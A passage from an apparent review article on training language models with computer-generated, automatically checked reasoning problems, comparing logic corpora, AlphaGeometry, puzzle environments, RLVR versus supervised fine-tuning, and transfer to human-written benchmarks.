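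Their explanation is that people reason in large steps, each of which takes many axioms to express, and that the model could not build long proofs. Even after training on proofs of up to eight steps, it completed 23.7% of three-step proofs, 7.5% of four-step proofs and almost none beyond five. The number of possible proofs grows roughly as A^d, where A is the number of rules and d the number of steps. With eight steps, two rules give 256 possibilities and ten rules give 100 million.

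The 2024 paper calls its method Additional Logic Training. Its corpus, FLD×2, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 words and uses about 50 rules, including common compound rules that would otherwise take many steps. It also has more deceptive distractors. For example, if a conclusion requires both A and B, the problem may supply only A. Morishita and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 100,000 of these problems and tested it on 31 benchmarks, none of them from the training corpora. They did the same with three older corpora. The table gives average scores in percent.

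| Additional training | All 31 | Logic | Math | Code | Language inference | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 | 73.7 | 67.7 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 60.4 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| RuleTaker | 62.7 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 | 75.4 | 68.4 |
| FLD | 64.2 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 75.3 | 68.5 |
| FLD×2 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 52.4 | 76.1 | 68.5 |

The PARARULE-Plus row is a useful control. PARARULE-Plus is also computed logic data, but it raised the overall average by only 0.4 points, compared with 4.4 for FLD×2, so neither additional training nor clean answers alone can explain the larger gain. The design of the generator matters, although the refinements between FLD and FLD×2 made little difference.

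Two other results complicate the argument that reasoning is separable from knowledge. Using a smaller model, the team cut the vocabulary of FLD×2 to 100 words, which should have made it harder to learn that the content is arbitrary. The overall average fell from 52.0% to 51.4%, but the logic average stayed at 52.2%. The team also found that the method worked only with a special optimizer that keeps the model's parameters close to their original values. Without it, the trained models did worse than models without the additional training. A model stores logic and facts in the same parameters, so the invented facts had presumably displaced real ones.

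AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, is the most striking early success. Geometry proofs often need an auxiliary construction, a point or line that the problem does not mention. Suppose we want to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. One proof adds the midpoint D of BC, so that the line AD splits the triangle into two congruent halves. A deduction program can finish the proof once it has D, but there are infinitely many points it could add.

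Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, generated examples of such choices in four steps:

1. A program draws a random figure.
2. A symbolic engine deduces every fact that it can from the figure.
3. For each fact, the program traces back through the deductions to find the parts of the figure that the proof needs.
4. Any part that the proof needs but the statement does not mention becomes an auxiliary construction, which the model must learn to supply.

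Three days of computation on 100,000 processors produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, of which 9 million used auxiliary constructions. A small language model trained only on this data alternated with the engine to solve 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), none of which were in the training data. The engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for adding points.

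The advantage over purely symbolic methods was smaller than it first appeared. Trinh and colleagues reported that the previous best method, an algebraic technique called Wu's method, solved 10 problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) cites later work in which Wu's method solved 15. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine solves 21 without a language model.

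Chervonyi and colleagues trained the successor on about 300 million theorems from larger random figures, half of them with auxiliary constructions, up from 9%. They avoided starting from human-written problems, partly to rule out contamination. The system solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the original, but this gain can't be attributed to the new data alone because they also improved the engine, the search and the language model. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that Google DeepMind also used the system for the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO.

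### The case for realistic data

Of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry2 did not solve, six could not be stated in its formal language, which cannot express inequalities or an arbitrary number of points. The generator could not produce such problems either. Supporters of realistic data argue that a model can learn from any generator only what the generator's author has formalized. Trinh and colleagues write that using their method in another field would require formal definitions of the field's objects, a way to sample random premises, an engine that draws conclusions from them, and a procedure for tracing those conclusions back. They note that the first two are already difficult in combinatorics. It is hard to imagine any of the four covering more than a small part of medical advice or contract law.

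The solver of a natural problem also has to choose a mathematical model. The generator of the coin problem starts from two equations, so the language model only has to recover them from the text. Someone deciding whether to repair an old car has to work out which quantities matter before calculating anything. Even in geometry, people translated the problems into AlphaGeometry's language by hand. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that such translation often requires reformulating a problem and resolving ambiguities. In their test, Google's Gemini model successfully translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express.

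Some questions also depend on knowledge and context. Morishita and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about which characteristic is least critical to a beaver building a home in an aquatic environment. The options are waterproof fur, webbed hind feet, large sharp teeth and a flat tail. A beaver needs its teeth to cut wood, so one could argue for any of the options. The expected answer is the teeth, because the emphasis is on the aquatic environment. Rules of deduction can't settle this, and the team's trained model still got the question wrong. They conclude that a model needs additional training for such questions.

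Some tasks have no computable answer. A program can check whether a summary has fewer than 100 words, but not whether it is good. To train on such tasks, developers need judgments from people or from a model, and they have to accept some noise in those judgments.

Much of this case comes from limits that advocates of computed data report themselves. Kabra and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that real training data from the target task still do better than their generated questions. Developers support the case more directly by building realistic tasks. For Mellum2, JetBrains made its own collection of programming tasks in twelve languages, such as debugging from an error report and fixing security weaknesses, and rewarded the model according to the share of tests its code passed. So a program can check answers to realistic problems, at least in software.

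*More Data or Better Data?* (2025) gives some support from mathematics. It compares existing datasets and ways of making new problems in an industrial training pipeline, and finds that careful selection consistently beats greater volume. The experiments used fairly small models, and they are stronger evidence against relying on unlimited supply than for natural problems, because a developer can also select good computed problems.

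### What developers mix

A mixed position combines the main points of both sides. *The Imitation Game* (2026) turns competitive programming tasks into reasoning problems told as stories. For supervised fine-tuning, it mixes these problems by default with an equal amount of ordinary mathematics data, because training on a single source made models forget other skills. Morishita and colleagues used a special optimizer to deal with this forgetting.

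Several technical reports on open models from 2025 and 2026 describe similar mixtures for reinforcement learning.

| Report | Logic and puzzle data | Some of the other data |
|---|---|---|
| *Every Step Evolves* | Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles, truth-teller puzzles, visual patterns | Math, code, science, problems from real user interactions |
| *INTELLECT-3* | Logic problems from SynLogic | Math, code, science, research, software engineering |
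| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Reasoning Gym | Math, code, science, safety, long documents, tool use |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Reasoning Gym, about 13% of prompts | Code, math, tool use, instruction following, knowledge |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | "Inductive and transductive reasoning" | Terminal use, office work, software engineering, search |

*Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes Ring-1T, a model with about a trillion parameters. *INTELLECT-3* and *Nemotron 3 Super* both use audited libraries, as mentioned earlier, and *Nemotron 3 Super* lists 21 training environments and 37 datasets in all. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA puts much of the emphasis on practical work and varies the software through which the model acts, so that the model does not come to depend on one setup.

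JetBrains trained two versions of Mellum2, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. Each version's training pool had about 260,000 prompts, including 35,000 from Reasoning Gym. JetBrains said it wanted to keep the reasoning tasks broad without committing to one format. These generated puzzles made up about 13% of the pool, but the share of data with computed answers was larger, since programs also check the mathematics, code and much of the rest.

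The puzzles' share of the training may also differ from their share of the pool. At 256 prompts per step, the direct version used about 128,000 prompts in 500 steps, and the reasoning version used only 25,600 in 100 steps. If the puzzles kept their 13% share, the reasoning version learned from roughly 3,500 of them. The actual number may be quite different, because JetBrains discarded every prompt on which all the model's attempts earned the same reward, which would have removed puzzles that were too easy or too hard.

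The benchmark results do not isolate the puzzles' contribution, because the model trained on the whole mixture at once. During reinforcement learning, the direct version improved from 29.9% to 41.7% on the AIME mathematics competition, while its rate of detecting false premises in questions fell from 24% to 18%. Any part of the mixture could have caused that fall, including the tidy problems that an advocate of realistic data might blame. These reports are good evidence that developers find generated puzzles worth including, but weak evidence of how much the puzzles help.

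### The case that exactness matters less

One argument for this view is that the gains come from a small amount of training. Llama 3.1 70B was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens, and Morishita and colleagues then trained it on about 0.1 billion tokens of logic problems, or one token for every 150,000 of pretraining. That may be too little to teach reasoning from scratch, but enough to make a model use what it had already learned.

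The way reinforcement learning works also supports this view, since GRPO can only reinforce the kinds of attempt that the model already sometimes produces. Kabra and colleagues credit two 2025 papers, one by Shao and colleagues and one by Yue and colleagues, with the suggestion that this training surfaces existing knowledge.

A common way to look for existing ability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

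pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a p = 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@256 of 99.4%. Training that raises p to 60% makes the model far more useful but adds little to pass@256. If training taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, pass@k should rise even when k is large.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. Its experiments trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately on mathematics, logic, puzzles and science, and tracked its score on 500 competition mathematics problems. Mathematics training raised the score by 25.7 points (from 40.6% to 66.3%), and logic training raised it by 24.2 points (from 36.4% to 60.6%). The paper describes all four kinds of data as rapidly activating the model's mathematical ability. If logic problems work almost as well as mathematics problems, the subject of the training data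 cannot matter much for this test. But advocates of computed data can also cite the result as evidence that reasoning skills transfer between subjects.

Kabra and colleagues object that their fictional questions share no facts with the real world, so their models cannot have improved by recalling facts from pretraining. Their models also handled more complex questions than any in the training data. This is a good reply to the claim that training surfaces memorized facts, but a weaker one to the claim that it surfaces a skill, because a pretrained model may already know how to link one fact to the next.

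AlphaGeometry's language model and Lample and Charton's model started from random parameters and were trained only on computed data, so the data could not have been drawing out an earlier ability. Computed data can therefore teach a model from scratch, at least in a narrow field. Whether it also teaches new abilities to a large pretrained model is a separate question.

If training mostly selects among abilities the model already has, wrong answers may do limited harm, because rewards would only need to favor useful behavior more often than not. Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards test to what extent this is true.

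Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, accept that models do better when they write intermediate text before an answer, but deny that this text has to be a meaningful line of reasoning, since RLVR usually rewards only the final answer. They argue that writing "aha" only gives the model one more word to work from in its next computation, and doesn't reflect a sudden realization. They speculate that intermediate text helps the model fit itself to the solutions.

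DeepSeek's first-stage model improved a lot on the AIME, but its traces tended to mix English and Chinese. DeepSeek added data and filtering to make the released model's traces easier to read. Kambhampati and colleagues think such efforts come from mistaking traces for thoughts. GPT-4's results on FLD also show that a model can reach the right answer without correct steps. It gave the right label about four times as often as it gave both the right label and a correct proof, though guessing accounts for some of the difference. Direct evidence has to come from training on deliberately corrupted traces.

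The two arguments support tolerating different kinds of errors. Kambhampati and colleagues question the need for valid steps, but the training they describe still relies on a verifier that judges final answers correctly, so someone could accept their position and still want every reference answer to be right.

### Where the predictions differ

The table sets out what each view would lead one to expect. Its holders do not all state these predictions themselves.

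| Question | Train on clean computed data | Train on realistic data | Exactness matters less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do computed problems improve results on natural ones? | Yes, especially with varied generators | Only where the generator covers the skills required | Yes, if the model already has the ability; many other problems would work too |
| Do wrong reference answers do much harm? | Yes, they corrupt the main advantage of the data | Some, but a lack of realism may cost more | Little, while rewards still favor useful behavior |
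| Must the reasoning steps be correct? | Yes, when the model learns from worked solutions | No firm prediction | No, a suitable form may be enough |
| Can clean problems prepare a model for messy ones? | Yes, if generators add distractors and omit facts | No, natural mess is too varied to program | Only if pretraining has already supplied the ability |
| Does pass@k rise when k is large? | Yes, because the model learns new skills | Only for skills that the training problems contain | Hardly at all |

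Pretraining offers another test because a model at the start of pretraining has almost no abilities to draw out. If computed data help at that stage, the model must be learning something from them, though it could be learning a useful form instead of logic. Comparing structured data with scrambled versions of the same data would help show which it is learning.

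## Whether training on computed problems improves performance on natural ones

In most experiments on transfer, researchers take a pretrained model, train it briefly on computed problems, and test it on problems from elsewhere, usually exams, competitions or questions about Wikipedia articles. People wrote most of these test problems, so the wording and subjects are natural. But nearly all of them are well posed and have one short answer, so a gain on them is only weak evidence that the model will better handle vague or incomplete requests.

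### Narrow generators, distant tests

Kabra and colleagues used HotpotQA, a test for which computed training data seem badly suited. The model reads several Wikipedia passages, some irrelevant, and must combine facts from two of them. Its F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words of its answer overlap with those of the reference. The team trained small models with RLVR, each on 10,000 problems from one of four generators. PhantomWiki produces questions about fictional people, and GSM-∞ produces arithmetic stories with 2 to 20 operations. The other two generators, both from Reasoning Gym, produce questions about how two people in a family tree are related and about which speakers are lying.

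All four generators improved results on HotpotQA and on four similar tests. The clearest figures are for the arithmetic stories, which contain no facts about the world and have only numbers as answers. Training on them raised the HotpotQA score of Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, from 0.36 to 0.48, and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.59 to 0.67.

A model can also gain on such a test by learning to give its answer in the format the scoring program requires. To measure this effect, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for using the required answer tags, regardless of what was inside them. Qwen3-0.6B reached only 0.38 this way, so better formatting explains little of its rise to 0.48. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, however, went from 0.02 to 0.43 on the format reward alone, so anyone who tested only that model could have mistaken better formatting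 for better reasoning.

Kabra and colleagues write that format training does not help the Qwen3 models, but Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with it. The model reached 0.67 with arithmetic stories, and with a standard error of about 0.02, the difference between the two scores could be chance. Two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, improved less consistently. Size may not be the reason, since memory limits forced the team to sample 8 and 4 attempts per problem for these models instead of 16.

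In physics, the training and test problems are more alike. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained five models on numeric questions from their mechanics simulator. They tested the models mainly on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, and also on 512 problems from a well-known Indian textbook. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Simulator questions | Olympiad, before | Olympiad, after | Textbook, before | Textbook, after |
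|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6,400 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,400 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 44.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6,400 | 16.1 | 20.5 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6,400 | 19.8 | 25.2 | 50.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3,200 | 35.6 | 40.0 | 53.9 | 59.0 |

One olympiad problem is worth 1.3 points, so a gain of 4.4 points means three or four more problems solved. A single gain of that size could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for all five models improving on both tests. The gains do not shrink steadily as the models get larger.

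The 32-billion-parameter model also improved on other tests. Its accuracy on mechanics questions from India's engineering entrance examination rose from 34.4% to 52.3%, which Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute to the close match between that exam and their simulator. Part of the gain could come from answer format, and a control like the one for HotpotQA would help to settle this. The model's accuracy also rose from 78.4% to 82.8% on 500 competition mathematics problems, and from 10.8% to 12.5% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of half a problem out of 30.

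The improvement depended on the type of training question. The smallest model scored 13.2% on the olympiad after training on numeric questions, but only 7.5% after symbolic questions and 5.8% after reverse questions, the last almost exactly its score before training. All three types come from the same simulated scenes, so correct physics in the generator does not guarantee transfer.

### More kinds of task

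A model may stop learning from a multiplication generator even though the generator can produce unlimited problems. Zeng and colleagues tested this with nested collections of environments. The smallest contained only multiplication, the next added division, sorting and a number game, and the larger ones had 16 and 256 environments. They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on each collection and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments. Every model did better with each larger collection. The test problems were also computed, so this experiment measures transfer from one computed task to another.

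He and colleagues kept the total at about 16,000 problems and varied the number of environments the problems came from. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The model scored 65.9% before training. After training, it scored 75.2% with 400 environments, 69.9% with 100, and 71.2% with 25. The largest collection was clearly the best, but 25 environments did better than 100, which suggests that the choice of environments matters as well as their number.

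Their full dataset also helped with mathematics, although none of it came from a mathematics dataset. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME. These results are better evidence of transfer than the BBH result, because He and colleagues took some of their environments' topics from BBH's tasks. On a harder successor to BBH, the model's score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving the most common answer to each task would have scored 13.1%.

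Another way to get variety is to join existing environments. Xiang and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter models on 12,800 problems from 300 environments, used either singly or in chains. Some chained problems give the operations in order and ask for every intermediate result. Others hide the order, and the model has to find one that produces a given output. The tests covered programming, puzzles, long documents, instruction following and competition mathematics. Single environments raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's average score from 48.2 to 48.8, and chains raised it to 51.3. Qwen3-14B's average rose from 58.8 to 60.1 with single environments and to 61.1 with chains.

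Training on chains built from only 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 unchained environments. The experiment does not show whether practice in combining steps is what transfers, because the chained problems are also longer and harder, and some of them give partial credit.

### Compared with human-written training data

Computed problems need to be compared with human-written ones, not just with an untrained model, because a developer could spend the same training time on either. Where human-written problems exist for the target task, training on them still improves performance more. Kabra and colleagues trained the same models on 10,000 real questions from HotpotQA or one of two similar datasets, and each dataset gave the largest gain on its own test.

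Physics has no comparable public training set, so Prabhudesai and colleagues used 17,000 curated mathematics problems instead. These raised the 3-billion-parameter model's olympiad score from 5.7% to 10.0%, compared with 13.2% for the simulator questions. A mixture of the two gave 10.4%, which is odd if the simulator questions add something that the mathematics problems lack. Their Qwen3-30B scored 40.0%, compared with 38.6% for P1, a model that other researchers had trained on over 5,000 physics problems from olympiads and textbooks. The difference is about one problem, so the two models are best treated as tied, which is still a good result for training questions that nobody had to write or solve.

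The broadest comparison covers mathematics, programming and logic. Zeng and colleagues trained OpenThinker3-1.5B either on all 400 of their environments or on the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K, for the same number of steps. The model trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average across six benchmarks, although four of them were mathematics benchmarks, which should have favored DeepMath-103K. The two models scored similarly on the AIME, and the one trained on the environments scored higher on the other tests.

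Zeng and colleagues present their environments as far cheaper than DeepMath-103K, but they give no cost for the substantial work of writing 400 environments by hand. The environments are probably still cheaper per problem, since they can keep generating problems at almost no cost, but the published figures are too incomplete for a full comparison.

They also continued training ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours on 136,000 varied problems. About 1,100 GPU hours on the environments raised its average on the six benchmarks by 3.4 points, whereas another 3,600 hours on the old problems had raised it by only 0.5. This is useful to a developer whose model has stopped improving on its existing data. It is weaker evidence for computed problems in particular, because the comparison was with problems that had already stopped helping the model, and new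 human-written ones might have helped too.

### Collections that lower scores

Training on some computed data makes a model worse. Sileo and colleagues compared four collections of computed problems in the same setup, using SFT on answers without worked steps. The baseline trained SmolLM3-3B-Base, a model with 3 billion parameters, for 2,400 updates on an equal mix of educational web text and instruction data. In the other conditions, computed problems replaced 20% of that mix. The table gives average scores over five runs, in percent.

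| Computed data added | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH, algorithmic tasks | MMLU, less formal subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

DROP questions are about a passage and often require counting or arithmetic. LogiQA contains logic questions, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and the MMLU column covers 47 subjects outside mathematics, formal logic and computer science.

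Only Reasoning Core, the team's own collection, raised every score. It raised the DROP score by 8.6 points, but its other gains were between 0.6 and 1.7 points, and scores varied by up to about a point between runs. Reasoning Gym also raised the DROP score a lot but lowered the BBH score by 2.9 points. Procedural Warmup, a collection of abstract symbol tasks, lowered four of the five scores. A collection can lower a score even if its contents are correct, because it replaces a fifth of the ordinary data.

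The comparison favors Reasoning Core in some ways. Its developers designed it for SFT and gave it short answers, whereas Reasoning Gym and SynLogic kept formats designed mainly for reinforcement learning. DROP answers are also short, so part of the gain there may come from practice in answering briefly. Sileo and colleagues measured how well the model predicted long responses and found no loss, which suggests that training did not cause a general shift toward short answers. The model could still have become better at short answers where a question calls for them.

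It is hard to predict which tasks will help. When the team trained small models on one task at a time, grid and board puzzles were especially harmful, partly because describing a position takes many tokens. The ranking of tasks also changed from model to model. When two Reasoning Core tasks were compared, the same one was more useful for two models from the SmolLM2 family in 84% of cases. For the smaller of these models and OLMo-1B, which is from another family, the figure was only 67%. For the same pair on SynLogic tasks, it was 35%, below the 50% expected by chance. The team also trained on only the 50 Reasoning Gym tasks that had done best on a separate set of development problems. This improved results on LogiQA but did worse than the full collection on most other tests.

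### Supervised fine-tuning against RLVR

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 easy problems written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept only problems that GPT-5 also solved. The model writes its final formula as a short Python function, and a program compares the function's output with the reference at several test values. Because a model wrote the data, the answers are less certain than computed ones, but the problems are closer to what physicists ask.

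Woodward and colleagues tested models on 480 problems from textbooks, exercise books and university courses and 333 from physics manuscripts, all of which they used Gemini to rewrite in checkable form. They also tested on TPBench, a private set of problems written by people. They then compared RLVR with SFT on the same training problems. For SFT, they used correct solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

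On new problems from the easy set, SFT raised accuracy from 39.4% to 58.4%, compared with 54.1% for RLVR. RLVR did better on the problems that came from people. The table also includes results from two other studies. HotpotQA scores are F1 times 100, and the rest are percentages.

| Study and model size | Solutions used for SFT | Test | Before | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues, 0.6B | Written by a template | HotpotQA | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
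| Kabra and colleagues, 1.7B | Written by a template | HotpotQA | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, 32B | Written by stronger models | Physics Olympiad | 19.8 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Woodward and colleagues, 7B | Written by a stronger model | Textbooks and courses | 8.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| Woodward and colleagues, 7B | Written by a stronger model | Physics manuscripts | 19.1 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
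| Woodward and colleagues, 7B | Written by a stronger model | TPBench | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |

RLVR does better than SFT in every row. One likely reason is that SFT teaches the model to reproduce everything in a solution, including features that are useful only for the training task. The solutions for the arithmetic stories contain lines such as "Define adult wolf in Maple Creek as r; so r = 2". The 0.6-billion-parameter model learned this routine very well from SFT, and its accuracy on new arithmetic stories rose from 2% to 77%, compared with 65% for RLVR. But the routine doesn't help it find the name of a town in a Wikipedia passage. RLVR lets the model solve the stories in its own way, which is more likely to work on other questions.

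Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest a related reason. They trained a model on 200,000 solutions from OpenAI models, and they suspect that imitating those solutions moved it so far from its original behavior that it lost some of its earlier abilities. RLVR keeps the model closer to its original behavior because it reinforces the model's own attempts.

Woodward and colleagues trained a student model on solutions from three models, and the one that was weakest at the problems produced the best student. The student scored 58.4% on the easy set after training on that model's solutions, compared with 50.4% and 47.3% after training on those of the two larger models. They think the weakest model's style was closest to the student's own, with similar length and frequent self-correction.

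If drifting too far is the problem, SFT should transfer better when something limits the drift, and two results fit this. Sileo and colleagues mixed computed problems with four times as much ordinary data, and some of their collections improved results on natural tests. Morishita and colleagues got broad gains from SFT on logic problems, and those gains depended on an optimizer that limited the drift. So the table is evidence against imitating long solutions without limiting drift, rather than against SFT in general.

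The comparisons also don't fully isolate the effect of the training method, because RLVR uses many attempts per problem and usually far more computation than SFT. The SFT runs in quantum field theory took between one and five hours each. SFT on the medium problems, or on all three difficulty levels, did better on the human tests than the easy-set SFT in the table, so a better choice of solutions could narrow the gap.

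RLVR can fail too. Woodward and colleagues could not improve Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with it, perhaps because the model's developers had already trained it heavily. When Sileo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with RLVR on Reasoning Gym, its MMLU score fell to 43.2%. After the same training on Reasoning Core, the score was 62.5%. Each score comes from a single run, and the team suspects the Reasoning Gym run was unstable.

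### What carries over

The ability to link one step to the next is the best-supported candidate. MuSiQue, one of the tests Kabra and colleagues used, includes the answers to the smaller questions within each question. As training on fictional people or arithmetic stories went on, these correct intermediate answers appeared more often in the models' reasoning traces, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Better formatting would not explain this increase.

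Search and self-correction may carry over as well, but the evidence is harder to interpret. After RLVR, the quantum field theory model's correct solutions averaged 5,399 tokens, up from 3,594, and contained an average of 20.6 self-corrections, up from 12.9. Its wrong solutions contained fewer self-corrections than before. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to focus its effort where it helps. However, the trained model also solves harder problems, which need longer solutions. That alone would raise the averages for correct solutions, even if the model treated each problem as it did before.

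Training on computed problems improves scores on natural ones partly by teaching the model how to approach a test. He and colleagues' trained model beat the original by 9.3 points on BBH when the prompt contained no worked examples. With three worked examples, the lead was only 2.8 points, because the original improved and the trained model got slightly worse. Scores also depend on how the answers are read. The original model had scored 62.7% with three examples in an earlier study, and He and colleagues raised that to 70.4% without any training by asking for the answer in tags and accepting it in more forms.

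Problems about fictional families cannot teach a model real facts, such as which towns merged into a Tokyo ward. HotpotQA supplies these facts in its passages, so the gains there come from better use of information. In Sileo and colleagues' table, the science questions and the less formal MMLU subjects depend most on knowledge, and scores on them changed by little more than a point in either direction.

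In the quantum field theory study, however, factual errors fell with RLVR from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong solution, while mathematical, logical and coding errors stayed about as frequent. Woodward and colleagues had a language model classify the errors in wrong solutions to the 20 problems that improved most. One factual error was to claim that the square of a certain matrix is minus the identity, when it is the identity. The factual category also includes misreading the problem, so not all of the fall concerns physics. RLVR rewards a correct final result and doesn't supply facts, so the model had probably seen the correct facts in pretraining and learned to use them more consistently.

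That would also explain why training does little for problems far beyond the model's ability. The model's accuracy on the hardest generated problems in quantum field theory rose only from 0.3% to 1.2%, and it solved none of TPBench's research-level problems before or after training. Prabhudesai and colleagues give an encouraging example of a problem their simulator cannot produce, in which a rocket leaves a planet near a star. The original 32-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts, and the trained model succeeded in four. But the problem combines familiar laws of mechanics in a new way, and neither study offers much evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar concept from generated problems.

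### New ability or better reliability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR gives a model new abilities. Models trained with RLVR did better when k was small, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when k was large. The trained models had become more reliable on problems the originals could sometimes solve, but had lost some of the variety that occasionally let the originals solve a hard one. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model could extend the range of problems a model could solve.

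Lucky guesses inflate pass@k when k is large. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@16 of 99%. Pass@k is therefore more informative for programs and long formulas than for multiple-choice questions. Even a correct numerical answer can come from bad reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model a set of invented string operations, so that they knew which skills it had. They then used RLVR on problems that combine two operations. The model learned to combine operations it had not seen together in training and to handle longer combinations. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. This could count as a new skill, since the model could not do it reliably before, or as a better use of old ones, since the model already knew every operation. Either way, the result is consistent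 with the gains that Xiang and colleagues got from chained environments.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, suggests how both findings could be right. They trained models from scratch on generated problems, which let them control what the models had seen. RLVR raised pass@128 when the problems were just beyond what a model could already do, but not when the model had already mastered them or when they were far too hard. On this account, a developer who wants new ability has to keep the problems near the model's limit, and a generator with adjustable difficulty is well suited to that.

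Woodward and colleagues' results allow a partial check on problems that people wrote. The table gives pass@5, in percent.

| Test | Before | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, easy | 65.5 | 79.9 | 71.5 |
| Textbooks and courses | 21.1 | 22.7 | 29.5 |
| Physics manuscripts | 33.0 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| TPBench | 40.3 | 40.9 | 41.1 |

In the first row, imitating a stronger model improved pass@5 more than RLVR did, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings. The TPBench results also fit those findings. RLVR raised average single-attempt accuracy there by 5.7 points but pass@5 by only 0.8, so the model mostly became more consistent on problems it could already solve. On the textbook and manuscript problems, however, pass@5 rose by 8.4 and 6.8 points, more than single-attempt accuracy did.

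Those two gains suggest new ability, but five attempts are too few to confirm it. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time before training and 5% afterward, its pass@5 rises from 9.6% to 22.6%, even though it could already solve the problem. The rocket example has the same limitation, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about two-thirds of the time. Woodward and colleagues generated 100 attempts per problem, so their data would allow a stricter test.

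Model size also matters here. None of the SFT and RLVR experiments in the tables above used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most used 7 billion or fewer. Small models have more room for improvement of either kind. A much larger model may already link facts and correct itself reliably. Simple computed problems would then draw out less, and only much harder ones would teach it anything.

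## What symbolic data add early in pretraining

Nearly all the models in the transfer experiments had already been pretrained, so their gains could come from abilities they learned then. Several groups have instead trained new models briefly on abstract sequences before training them on any language. Researchers call this stage procedural pretraining or pre-pretraining.

### A stack as training data

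A stack is a store that works like a pile of plates: new items go on top, and only the top item can come off. In one warm-up task, the model reads a series of operations and then writes out what is left, from top to bottom:

A B C pop D | D B A

Each letter puts an item on the pile. "Pop" takes off the top item, here C, and D then goes on top of B. Training scores the model only on the part after the bar. To get that part right, the model has to match each pop with the item it removes, however far back that item is. Balanced brackets require the same kind of matching. In ( [ { } ] ), each closing bracket pairs with the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched.

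The symbols mean nothing outside the task, so developers often discard the weights tied to particular tokens before ordinary pretraining. They keep the other weights and use them as starting values in place of random numbers.

### The same loss from less text

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first tried such tasks on tiny models. In one test, the model saw 30 pairs of symbols and had to give the partner of one symbol. Accuracy was 11% without a warm-up and 98% after a warm-up on brackets. When the team shuffled the symbols within the warm-up sequences, the benefit disappeared, so the model had learned from the order of the symbols. But the same bracket warm-up lowered accuracy on one form of addition from 76% to 36%.

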